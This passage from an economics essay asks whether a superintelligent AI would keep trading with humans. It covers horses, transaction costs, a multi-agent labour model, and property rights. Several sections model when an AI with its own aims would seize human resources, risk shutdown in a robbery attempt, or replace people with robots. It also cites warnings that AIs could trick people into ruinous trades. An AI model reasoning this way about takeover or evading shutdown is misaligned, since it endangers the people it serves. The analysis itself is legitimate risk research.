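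Tabarrok says two developments would worry him. One is fairly expensive robots of roughly human intelligence, which could take many jobs without making society much richer. The other is people spending most of their income on status goods in virtual worlds, where only AIs can make what they want. He thinks both are unlikely. But neither covers the case in which AI makes society much richer and investors stop buying tools for people, which is closer to what happened to horses.

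### Horses had nothing to trade

A more basic objection is that horses never traded with anyone. They had no land or savings and couldn't refuse work, and sales of horses were deals between farmers. Ricardo's theorem concerns two parties who can each refuse a deal, so what happened to horses can't refute it.

On the wage claim, the objection applies to people who have something besides their labor, such as savings or a vote. Horses had no pensions and couldn't vote to tax tractors. A comment on Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007), a review of Clark's book, adds that horses can learn only a few occupations and don't protest when their owners sell them to the glue factory. The reviewer replied that it is hard to predict how adaptable people can become. Adaptability will help less if AI learns the new jobs as quickly as people do. People with neither savings nor a vote still have to support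 themselves by working, as horses did.

The example of horses therefore shows that a worker can have a comparative advantage in a growing economy, keep finding new jobs for a century, and then stop being worth the cost of its upkeep. It can't show how likely this is for humans, or when it would happen.

They are less informative about an AI with aims of its own. Lowenstein argues that such an AI could leave people without enough to live on even if it didn't dislike them, because it would always have other uses for the resources they need. He thinks neither trade nor competition between AIs would protect us, and he wants to stop or dramatically slow the development of advanced AI.

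Farmers' behavior supports his point about motives. Many were fond of their horses and kept the old ones after buying a tractor. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms. That share had risen to 49% by 1956, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. But the population was already shrinking in the 1920s, when farmers could easily have afforded to keep more horses and had no use for them.

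The comparison with horses is not enough to support his conclusion about trade. Farmers already owned their horses, so they never had to decide whether to respect a horse's property or pay for its cooperation. An AI dealing with people who own themselves and their land would have to make both decisions.

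## Subtracting the cost of dealing with humans

Cheaper hay didn't reduce the hours farmers spent looking after their horses, and an AI that hired people would also have overheads. To get a failed drive replaced, it would have to find a technician, tell her which drive to replace, wait while she did it, and check that she had pulled out the right one. It would also risk her not turning up or selling the new drive. Hiring her makes sense only if the AI's gain from the trade is larger than the total of these transaction costs.

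### How large a lead ends the trade

In the hotdog example, once Freedonia is *k* times faster than it was at the start, trading at the original price saves it 1/*k* of an hour. It can save at most 4/*k* of an hour, by buying 20 hotdogs at the lowest price Sylvania would accept. Suppose placing an order takes Freedonia a fixed amount of time. The table shows how fast Freedonia can get before it should make its own hotdogs.

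| Time each order takes | Trade ends at the original price when *k* passes | Trade ends at the lowest price when *k* passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 24 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 240 |
| 4 seconds | 900 | 3,600 |
| 0.1 seconds | 36,000 | 144,000 |

Amodei worried about AIs that are thousands of times more productive than people. At that point, spending a few seconds per order dealing with a human is enough to end the trade.

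The table is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that Freedonia never gets faster at placing orders. A faster AI would presumably also write instructions and check results faster. Let *g* be the time Freedonia originally saved by trading, and *a* the time it originally spent on the parts of dealing that speed up along with everything else. Let *b* be the cost of the parts that never speed up. Trade is then worthwhile as long as

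*g*/*k* > *a*/*k* + *b*, or *k* < (*g* − *a*)/*b*.

If *g* is an hour, *a* is 15 minutes and *b* is one second, trade ends when *k* reaches 2,700. If *b* is zero, trade continues no matter how fast Freedonia gets.

A lot therefore depends on what goes into *b*. Human slowness adds much to *b* only if something valuable stands idle during the wait. A technician might need two minutes to read an instruction that the AI wrote in a hundredth of a second, but the AI can do something else in the meantime. Suppose, however, that a server is down until somebody replaces a drive, which would take a robot 3.6 seconds and a technician an hour. Hiring the technician saves 3.6 seconds of the robot's time but loses almost an hour of the server's work. Painting the outside of the building is a better job for a person, because the servers keep running while the person paints.

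Long contracts also help. If Freedonia spends four seconds placing a single order for a year of weekly deliveries, trade at the original price lasts until *k* reaches 46,800 instead of 900. This only works for tasks done once per contract, though. If Freedonia has to inspect every hotdog, a longer contract doesn't reduce the inspection time per hotdog.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. They usually mean that ants have nothing we want, or that we could take it if they did. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) thinks these explanations are mostly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, carry glue to a crack in a wall, or check whether a foundation is rotting. We can't get most of this work by force, since attacking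 a colony gets us only some dirt and a few crumbs.

Grace also estimates that ants could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar, and she guesses that $5 would be enough to attract them. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs, and a colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass, finishing it in a few weeks. She expects the ants to do even better at jobs like cleaning pipes, which are much harder for people.

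In her view, we don't make this deal because we can't communicate with ants, so we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the concepts to understand an offer and the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a simple deal would be worth having, such as giving them a plate of honey in the garden if they all leave the house. Humans are different because an AI can talk to us.

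This is a good argument against treating a huge difference in power as proof that trade is impossible, but it is weaker evidence that AI would find us worth trading with. Ants can do things we can't, like walking through a pipe, so we would gain a lot from trading with them, and only the difficulty of communicating prevents it. An advanced AI could find it easy to communicate with us but have very little to gain from trade. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that we will then be less useful to it than ants could be to us. She adds that AI might become very powerful well before then, which would leave people some niche jobs for a while.

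### When explaining a task takes longer than doing it

Grace considers the objection that an AI might be so much more advanced than humans that talking to us would be as hopeless as talking to ants. She replies that two sides can trade without sharing all their concepts. For example, "Go over there and we won't kill you" is a simple idea that would be useful to communicate to ants.

In episode 44 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan raised a more practical version of the objection with Peter Salib, Goldstein's coauthor. Salib had suggested that an AI could hire humans to sweep around its server racks while it looked for prime numbers. Filan replied that a superintelligence might have highly optimized racks, with some parts that nobody can touch and others that a person can touch with one kind of broom but not another. Explaining all this might take the AI more effort than doing the sweeping.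 Salib agreed that transaction costs like this do prevent trades.

In terms of the formula, Filan is concerned that *a* could be larger than *g*. If an AI would take ten seconds to sweep the racks and twelve seconds to explain to a human how to do it, it should sweep them itself. That would still be true if it were a thousand times faster at both.

How often this happens depends on the job. An AI has to explain a routine task only once, and the person can then do it for years and teach others. The AI could also cover the delicate parts of its racks so that any broom would be safe, though the covers would take up space and might make cooling harder. Filan's objection is strongest for work that is different each time, because the AI then has to explain every job.

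The risk of being cheated is a separate cost. A buyer who takes goods and refuses to pay is better off than an honest buyer, unless somebody can punish him. In an example Salib gives on the podcast, cheating is worth 5 to the buyer if there are no courts. If the seller can sue, cheating is worth only 2, which is less than the buyer would gain from an honest deal. So the buyer pays, and usually nobody has to go to court.

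But courts are too expensive for small deals. Filan's phone had recently been stolen in Britain, and he was probably going to let the matter go because pursuing it would have cost more than the phone was worth. For small purchases, people rely more on reputation, which Salib says works best between people who deal with each other repeatedly.

AIs might find it hard to build that kind of reputation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent's promises may be only "cheap talk". Grace worried that an ant wouldn't remember a promise for five minutes, and an AI agent might not exist for that long. A technician working for such an agent would want to be paid in advance, or at least to have someone reliable hold the money until she finishes.

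### Does better AI make dealing with people cheaper?

AI has already made it much easier to find workers. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to RetailWire, within five minutes Luna had made profiles on three job sites, written a job description and posted the listings. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. The AI that runs the company's café also screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers.

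Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can post jobs for people and hold the payment in escrow until the work is done. The site opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. About a third of the 303 job posts in the study came from software rather than from people using the website.

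AI still makes mistakes when it instructs people. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of its café, where the AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

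This is almost the opposite of Filan's problem, because the baristas knew more about the kitchen than their manager did. A better AI wouldn't have bought the eggs, so in the near future, better AI should make dealing with people easier. Filan's problem would come later, if AI's work becomes too complicated to explain. The workers in San Francisco also didn't have to trust Luna, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

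In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to cut transaction costs dramatically. They note that much of the cost of using markets is the human labor of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them, and that AI could do all of this very cheaply. Some deals that are too much trouble today would then be worth making. They also expect new problems, such as markets clogged by agents that can apply for everything with almost no effort. But they explicitly leave out superintelligence, so their optimism is about agents that work for people, and may not apply to an AI that has its own aims and is far smarter than us.

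An AI that needs help can also run another copy of itself instead of hiring a person, so human employment depends partly on how easy those copies are to work with. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, so employers have to monitor them, while developers could design AI agents that never shirk. An AI could stop hiring people even as the cost of dealing with them falls, if the cost of dealing with its copies falls faster.

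AIs aren't yet very good at working together. *Organizing Intelligence* cites a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of their tasks, often because they misunderstood each other or lost information when handing work over. AI has improved a lot since then, but a 2026 estimate implies that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40–60%. This estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is one of the main reasons to use a team.

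### Fourteen workers and an AI that firms can copy

*Organizing Intelligence*, by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, models what happens to people's jobs as AIs get better at working together. It separates competence, or how good workers are at the tasks themselves, from coordination, or how well they stay productive as their team grows.

The paper's main example has fourteen people. Six are coders, with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers, with the reverse. Both groups have a coordination score of 0.75. The other two are coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 at either task but a coordination score of 0.97. Anyone who doesn't take a job gets an outside option worth 0.25 times the cost of running one copy of an AI, so a person will work for a quarter of what an AI costs.

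A team's competence, *L*, is the harmonic mean of its average skills, or 2 divided by (1/coding + 1/writing), so one weak skill lowers it a lot. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team of three coders and three writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5.

With *m* workers and an average coordination score of *c*, each worker produces

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1).

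The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off quickly. The last term is the loss from coordinating the team, which grows with team size when *c* is below 1. The best team size is then 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, which is 6 people when *c* is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95, and 174 when it is 0.99. If *c* is above 1, a bigger team always produces more per worker.

Before AI arrives, the best teams have three coders, three writers and one coordinator. The coders and writers ("specialists") earn 4.15 each and the coordinators earn 2.41 each. A coordinator working alone would earn only 0.70, but in a team she makes six better workers more productive. All of them earn far more than 0.25 because there are only fourteen of them. Economists call this extra income a scarcity rent, which a producer earns only because nobody can make more producers like it. Firms can make as many copies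 of the AI as they like at a cost of 1 each, so the AI never earns a scarcity rent.

The table shows what happens when firms can use four different kinds of AI, each of which is equally good at coding and writing.

| AI's abilities | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | Specialists earn | Coordinators earn | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Matches the average person | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
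| Beats everyone at tasks only | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Beats everyone at coordination only | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 13 |
| Beats everyone at both | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | no jobs | 12 |

An AI only as good as the average person takes nobody's job, but it cuts specialists' pay by 30% and coordinators' pay by 46%. Firms keep adding copies until the price of their output falls from 0.30 to 0.20. In a team of AIs, a specialist's average skill of 5 is about three times the AI's 1.69, so she replaces nearly three copies and earns 2.90. As in Restrepo's model, she earns the value of the compute she saves.

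### Why coordinators gain and then lose

When the AI's task skills rise to 12, coordinators start earning more than specialists, even though their own pay has dropped from 1.30 to 0.48. A specialist's skills are now worth less than half as much as an AI's. A coordinator's task skills are worth even less, but she is still better than the AI at keeping a team productive. In a team of seven AIs, this advantage is worth about 0.39 copies, and her own coding and writing add another 0.08.

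In another of the paper's examples, coordinators' pay rises outright at first, because improvements in AI lead firms to grow and good coordination is worth more in a larger team. Their pay then falls as the AI gets better at coordinating.

A coordinator can lose her job to AI while she is still better at coordinating. If the AI's task skills are at 12 and her coordination score is 0.97, the paper's formula implies that her value to a team of AIs drops below 0.25 when the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.91. Her remaining advantage at coordinating is then too small to make up for being so much worse at the tasks.

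Imas, Koh and Legg see signs of the early part of this pattern in today's job market. They cite studies in which employment of junior staff in jobs exposed to AI fell by 7.7–19%, while senior staff kept their jobs and their pay. These findings fit the model but aren't strong evidence for it, because senior staff also have more expertise and are usually harder to fire.

### Why specialists keep their jobs a little longer

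Surprisingly, the specialists still have work in the last row, where the AI is better than everyone at everything, but they no longer work alongside it. According to the paper's formula, ten of these AIs produce 664 units, but if a coder joins them, the team produces only 657. She lowers the average coordination score, which reduces output by more than her coding adds, so the AIs would be better off without her even if she worked for free. This is like Filan's objection, in that she could do useful work, but working with her loses more than it gains.

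Instead, the specialists form two teams of six and sell to a small market. In a large market, a giant AI firm could undercut them by making each unit for almost nothing. But buyers in the small market want at most 200 units, which fewer than four copies of the AI could produce, so the AI benefits little from its ability to work in huge teams. Each copy then produces about 51 units, while each specialist produces 13.8. A copy is therefore 3.7 times as productive as a specialist but costs four times as much as a specialist's outside option, so the specialists can produce each unit slightly more cheaply.

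Comparative advantage does keep people in work here, but only by a small margin. The specialists earn 0.27 and would leave if they earned less than 0.25. If the AI became about 7% cheaper to run, or about 8% more productive, they would lose their jobs too. Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold annual fall in cost for exam questions, and at that rate a 7% fall would take about ten days.

### How all twelve specialists can lose their jobs at once

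The outcome depends heavily on the outside option. In a separate calculation, Imas, Koh and Legg raise it from 0.25 to 1, so that nobody will work for less than the cost of running an AI. They set the AI's task skills at 4 and gradually improve its coordination from 0.80.

All twelve specialists have jobs at first, but their pay falls from 1.14 toward 1 as the AI improves. When the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, a copy in a well-sized team produces 13.8 units, as much as a specialist does. By then the specialists earn the least they would work for, so they can't compete by accepting less. Because they work in identical human-only teams, AI firms undercut them all at once, and all twelve lose their jobs.

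With an outside option of 0.25, the same improvement would have lowered specialists' pay slightly, but none of them would have lost their jobs. Firms would have kept hiring them until an AI copy could produce four times as much as a specialist, or about 55 units.

Jobs disappear gradually if people and AIs work in the same teams. In another example, the AI's coordination score is 0.96. As its task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3, the number of human specialists in a mixed team falls steadily from about 4.6 to zero. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) A mixed team can replace one person at a time with an AI, but a human-only team either beats its AI competitors on price or goes out of business.

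The model doesn't distinguish between two reasons workers might refuse a lower wage, though the difference matters a great deal to them. They may have another source of income, such as a farm or shares. In that case the specialists lose nothing when their jobs disappear, because they were earning 1 and can still get 1. But they may also refuse because they couldn't afford to eat on less. If data centers drive up the price of food and housing, the lowest wage people can live on rises, and they could suddenly lose their jobs with nothing to fall back on.

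Cheaper compute has the same effect as a better outside option, because firms compare the two costs. *Organizing Intelligence* proves more generally that firms will hire only AIs if running an AI costs no more than a person's outside option and the AI is better at everything than any team people could form.

### What the model leaves out

The numbers are only an illustration. Imas, Koh and Legg call their formula for output "a little 'ad hoc'" and say their scenarios aren't forecasts. Their analysis ends when AI first becomes better than everyone at both tasks and coordination, and doesn't cover what would happen to people's jobs if AI kept improving.

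The cost of running an AI stays at 1, and firms can run as many copies as they want at that price. These assumptions rule out Smith's main hope for human wages, that compute will stay scarce and get more expensive as demand grows. But they also leave out falling compute costs, which would hurt the specialists.

The model gives each person a single coordination score, regardless of whom she works with. But someone who is excellent at running a team of people might be no use to a thousand AIs that work much faster than she can read their messages. The model could therefore overstate how secure coordinators are.

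Firms can also buy from one another without transaction costs, so the specialists in the last row can sell their work without buyers having to find them, explain the task or check the results. This simplification is reasonable if the customers are people, who would have much the same trouble buying from anyone. It is less reasonable if the customer is an AI with its own aims, which would have to deal with the specialists across the gap that Filan describes.

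Such an AI would gain very little from hiring human specialists. Even if each accepted 0.25, hiring all twelve instead of running more copies would save the AI only about 0.23 of the cost of running one copy. If finding, instructing and checking each specialist cost more than 2% of what a copy costs to run, the AI would do better not to hire them.

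## Comparing trade with taking what humans have

So far, the comparison has been between trade and no trade. If Freedonia stops buying Sylvania's hotdogs, Sylvania keeps its kitchens and can still feed itself. For the Portuguese under the English dictator in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the alternative to trade is death. An AI strong enough to take Sylvania's kitchens would keep trading only if trade were worth more to it than the kitchens.

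### The condition for trade

Let *T* be the value to an AI of all its future dealings with people, *R* the value of the resources it could take from them, and *C* the cost of taking them. The AI does better by trading as long as

*T* > *R* − *C*.

Grace writes in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* that, at first glance, a creature with the power to take someone's property would do so if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, were worth more than anything the owner might produce with it.

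Comparative advantage implies only that *T* is above zero before transaction costs. It implies nothing about *R*, which depends on how much the AI could do with the resources. An AI that took the resources might also keep some of *T* if it could force people to keep working, as conquerors who took land have sometimes done.

### Hamburgers and cat videos

In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a person who needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. To make a video, the AI gives up four hamburgers and the person gives up one, so the person should make the videos. If she trades a video for two hamburgers, she gets them for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20.

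The AI has gained 10 joules from the trade, but it could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules she spent on hers. Trade is the better choice only if the AI would have to use more than 9,990 joules to take her energy. Driving a harder bargain hardly changes this, because the AI gains only 15 joules even if it gives her one hamburger, the least she would accept.

If the AI became ten times as efficient at both jobs, the same trade would save it only 1 joule, while her energy would be enough for 5,000 videos. Absolute advantage therefore matters a great deal when comparing trade with theft, even though it doesn't affect whether trade is better than no trade.

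Armstrong adds that if the person could make a hundred videos a day, and the universe lasted only one day, the AI would try to take her energy even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. At those odds it could expect to make one extra video, but this leaves out the trade it would lose. Trading for all hundred videos would save the AI 1,000 joules, and it could take a million joules from her, so it should try only if its chance is better than 1 in 1,000. That is still a very small chance, so his conclusion holds. But both figures assume that the AI loses nothing else by failing.

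### What a failed attempt would cost

Suppose the AI has energy of its own and people will shut it down if it tries to rob them and fails. It then has to weigh what it could gain against the risk of losing everything it has. The table shows how likely success must be before attempting robbery is better than a trade that gains the AI 10 joules.

| AI's own energy for every 10,000 joules people have | Chance of success needed |
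|---|---|
| none | 0.1% |
| 1,000 joules | 9.2% |
| 10,000 joules | just over 50% |
| 100,000 joules | 91% |

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it are less of a threat than the usual analysis of very powerful AIs suggests. A lower chance of winning also gives them less reason to fight rather than cooperate.

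Trade barely affects these figures, though. Without it, the 9.2% in the second row would be 9.1%. The AI holds back because it might lose what it already has. But an AI that controls ten times as much energy as people do might be 91% sure that they couldn't shut it down. An AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway has nothing to lose, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have property.

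Fighting also destroys things. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side has 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If both attack, each ends up with 1,000, which destroys two-thirds of the total. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. This destroys 1,000, but the attacker still gains 2,000 because the victim bears the whole loss. Destruction deters an attacker only if the attacker bears enough of the loss. Salib and Goldstein rely on repeated trade to make peace worth more than attacking, which depends on how long the trade lasts.

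Armstrong points out that most of a country's value is in its infrastructure, which an invader has to rebuild, and its people, whom an invader has to win over. He gives this as one reason countries don't invade their trading partners more often. An AI with no use for offices or office workers would lose less by ruining them.

### Buying what people own

An AI might still want to avoid damaging a mine or a power station. Suppose a mine is worth $20 million to its owners and $100 million to an AI. Seizing it would cost the AI $10 million and do $40 million of damage, so the AI would gain $50 million. If it buys the mine for $30 million instead, it gains $70 million and the owners gain $10 million. Salib and Goldstein argue that purchases like this could make peace more valuable to AIs than conflict, even if they had no use for human labor.

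The AI also won't pay more for the mine than the $50 million it would cost to seize it, although a buyer that had to respect the owners' rights might pay $95 million. If better weapons cut the total cost of seizing it to $15 million, the AI will offer no more than that. The owners would rather keep the mine than sell it at that price, but if they refuse, the AI will seize it.

The United States government bargained with Indian tribes from a similar position. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its superior military strength to lower the prices it paid for the tribes' land. It bought most of the land it obtained early in the century, and later took land by force.

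Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney studied the same change in a 1994 paper. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, they found frequent treaties and few battles from the country's founding until about 1830. As the frontier moved west, war became the main way of settling disputes. They argued, in The American Conservative's summary, that each side compared the cost of raiding with the cost of trading. Better weapons lowered the cost of raiding, while clear land rights that other tribes recognized lowered the cost of trading. This is decent evidence that a long period of peaceful trade doesn't guarantee that it will continue, since a fall in *C* can end it even if both sides have as much to trade as before.

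Salib and Goldstein accept that buying resources protects people only until they have sold them. After selling the mine, its former owners have $30 million, and the AI can weigh trading for that money against taking it. If they have already spent it on medicine, they have nothing left for the AI to steal or buy. Renting out the mine would avoid this problem, but then the AI would save the rent by seizing the mine.

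In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest prolonging the protection with a system that would destroy resources AIs value if AIs took over. They compare it to Russia's "Dead Hand", which could launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. In Armstrong's example, the system would have to destroy more than 99.9% of the person's energy to make trade the better choice for the AI, unless it also destroyed things the AI already had. People would also have to stop the AI from disabling the system first.

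A clever AI might not need force to get resources cheaply. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) warn in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that AIs much smarter than people could trick them into a series of legal trades that left them with almost nothing.

### Whether AI would bother with Earth

Yudkowsky argues against the view that powerful AIs would leave Earth alone because the Solar System has so much more to offer. He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson shell, a vast structure around the Sun that captures its light. Leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and being able to afford that easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to send it to a stranger.

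In terms of the condition, the AIs would compare *R* with what it would take to close the hole and with whatever they would lose by closing it. *R* is tiny compared with everything else they have, but they have no reason to make that comparison.

Yudkowsky compares people's hope of paying for the sunlight to a plan to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. Even if Arnault thought a cookie was worth $77, he would buy a cheaper one elsewhere.

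By a rough calculation, human work would save an AI much less sunlight than it takes to grow people's food in the usual way. Suppose all eight billion people worked around the clock, and an AI would need a kilowatt of sunlight to replace each of them. Their work would save it 8 terawatts, while Earth receives about 174,000. People could live on less than that total, but if a hectare of wheat feeds 16 people, feeding everyone takes 500 million hectares, which receive roughly 600 terawatts of sunlight.

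Yudkowsky says his example refutes only the claim that the size of the Solar System will keep people safe from AIs that don't care about them. It doesn't show that AIs won't care. Some readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and that an AI with even a slight fondness for humanity might spare people some sunlight. Yudkowsky doesn't expect AIs to have that fondness, but he argues that point separately. He adds that an AI that did care wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep people alive, since human bodies need only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

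The example also assumes that at least one AI wants all the energy it can get. Yudkowsky's reply to people who hope for easygoing AIs is that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would count it as a failure and build another.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and suppose that an AI cares what happens in some of them, but not in the one where people live. They prove that if taking resources from that region yields at least as much as it uses up, and the AI can achieve more elsewhere with the resources it gains, then every optimal plan involves taking them.

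In their simplest example, each region is a row of ones and zeros. The AI wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. Changing a zero to a one takes a unit of energy, which the AI can get by burning a digit somewhere else. As long as there are enough zeros to change, it burns every digit in the region it doesn't care about, or all but one.

Anyone who thinks an indifferent AI would leave people alone has to argue that people's resources aren't worth collecting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible. A square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on an average square meter hold another 100 million joules.

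The proofs are sound, but the model accounts for other AIs' reactions to the theft only by assuming that the AI can predict the consequences of its actions. If other AIs would punish it, the AI could lose much more by taking resources than it uses up in collecting them.

### Replacing people with better partners

Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that even an AI that wanted somebody to trade with could eliminate humans and trade with a better partner instead. They note that people already treat other species this way, for example by clearing a forest to build homes.

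Suppose trading with the people in a valley is worth 10 a year to an AI, and trading with robots that run on the valley's energy would be worth 50. The AI would benefit from replacing the people if removing them and building and maintaining the robots cost less than 40 a year in total. The objection is therefore about *R*, because the best use of people's resources might be to support a different workforce.

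Salib and Goldstein's prime-searching AI hires human technicians to maintain its servers. Losing them would be a serious problem while it has no robots that can do their work. But the AI could keep paying them while it builds the robots, and reconsider whether to keep trading once the robots are ready.

If the new partners are AIs that own property, they might hesitate to trade with an AI that robbed its previous partners.

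### Shared property law as protection

Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer law to values* (2009) that people should worry less about whether robots share their values and more about whether robots obey the law. He compared humanity to someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect her property. He thought people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people.

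Grace at first found Hanson's argument unlikely, but she partly came around to it. Without law, she writes, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law works because a very large group commits to siding with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without being reported, and everybody they approach risks punishment for listening. If they succeed, they belong to a smaller group whose members all know that robbing minorities works. The members don't have to be human or feel sorry for the victims for this to work.

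Assadi develops the argument furthest in *The case for AI property rights*. He works for Mechanize, the company that wants to automate all work. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that AIs will want to hire people. If they don't, people could live entirely on rent and dividends. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property, when they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterward, so people would stop working and investing.

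The condition can include this by adding the AI's own risk to *C*. Suppose an AI owns property worth $1,000 and would get $10 as its share from robbing people. If robbing them raised its chance of losing its own property by more than 1 percentage point, it should leave them alone. The less people have, the smaller the risk needed to deter the AI. If they had only Earth's share of the Sun's output, a rise of one in two billion would be enough to deter an AI that owned the rest. In this calculation, the size of the Solar System does help people, as long as robbing them makes AIs at least slightly less safe from one another.

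Assadi's evidence that it would comes largely from Russia after the revolution. He told Filan (2026), in episode 48 of the AXRP podcast, that when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. There was also a civil war, so confiscation wasn't the only cause. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the economy needed. Filan objected that AIs could take property only from owners who produce nothing.

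Assadi replied that useful AIs will become obsolete too. When better models replace them, they will have savings but no work, like people, so they won't want a rule that lets others rob those who are no longer useful. This is a good reply if AI keeps improving and older models can't keep up, but an AI that can upgrade itself indefinitely need never become useless. Assadi asked why people couldn't upgrade themselves as well, and Filan answered that an AI is probably much easier to modify than a brain.

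### Property law that leaves people out

Critics answer that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him concludes that he would steal from his neighbors. Two AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that they both trust. They could then check whether a partner was honest instead of guessing from how it had treated people.

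Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well, because neural networks are hard to understand even for the AIs that run on them, and one side could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. But the example of the eggs doesn't require inspection, only a line that everyone can see between owners and people who don't count. American slavery had such a line. For generations, the law protected white people's property while treating millions of Black people as property, and this didn't make white owners expect to be enslaved next.

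Grace sees the same danger. If the boundary around the victims is obvious enough, the robbers can expect the others on their side to join in, and nobody on that side needs to fear that the robbery will spread. She thinks people would be safer among many different kinds of robots, including robot-human mixtures, all under the same laws, and that starting with separate laws for each group would be terrible.

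Assadi accepts that the argument fails in some cases, such as when a single AI has outgrown all its rivals and has no other AIs to worry about. He thinks this could happen if AI improved its own software explosively, which he gives a 5–10% chance. His clearest historical case of total confiscation that benefited the takers is the British colonization of Tasmania, where he says the Tasmanians had no authorities for the settlers to negotiate with. By contrast, a man selling ice cream on a beach is far less sophisticated than Amazon, but both are subject to the same law, and his property is safe.

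People are probably safer, then, if AIs arrive gradually and work in mixed organizations with humans. But current law distinguishes very clearly between people, who can own property, and AIs, which are property. Giving AIs property rights would blur that distinction. It would also let them accumulate wealth, which would make it easier for them to take what people have if they later decided to.

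## Estimating how long cooperation lasts

One deal with humans is worth much less to an AI than everything people own, but many years of deals might be worth more. That depends on how long trade lasts and whether it loses value over time.

### The repeated game

In Salib and Goldstein's model of war, a side that attacks alone gets 5,000. Once AIs can make contracts, the model becomes a repeated game. In each round, humans and an AI each choose between attacking and trading. Any attack ends the game. If both trade and keep their word, each gains 3 and they can play again.

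An attack yields far more than one exchange, but 1,667 exchanges yield a total of 5,001, which is more than the attack. A side that expects at least that many exchanges should therefore prefer to trade. At one exchange a day, reaching that total would take about four and a half years.

In this model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however many rounds came before, so it loses everything it has earned from trade. Robbers usually keep their earlier earnings, so an AI that has earned 6,000 from trade and then seizes 5,000 would have 11,000. If attackers keep their earnings, past trade does not deter an attack, and cooperation lasts only while at least 1,667 exchanges remain.

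Salib and Goldstein's appendix has a three-round version in which each honored exchange is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. Three exchanges are worth 12, so both sides cooperate to the end. But if the AI could keep the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, it would finish with 18 if it attacked in the third round and only 12 if it traded.

### The rights that make exchange possible

Humans and AIs can't solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other, because if the AI broke it, there might be no courts left to sue in. But a court can enforce a contract to swap computing time for a vaccine, because courts would still exist if one side cheated.

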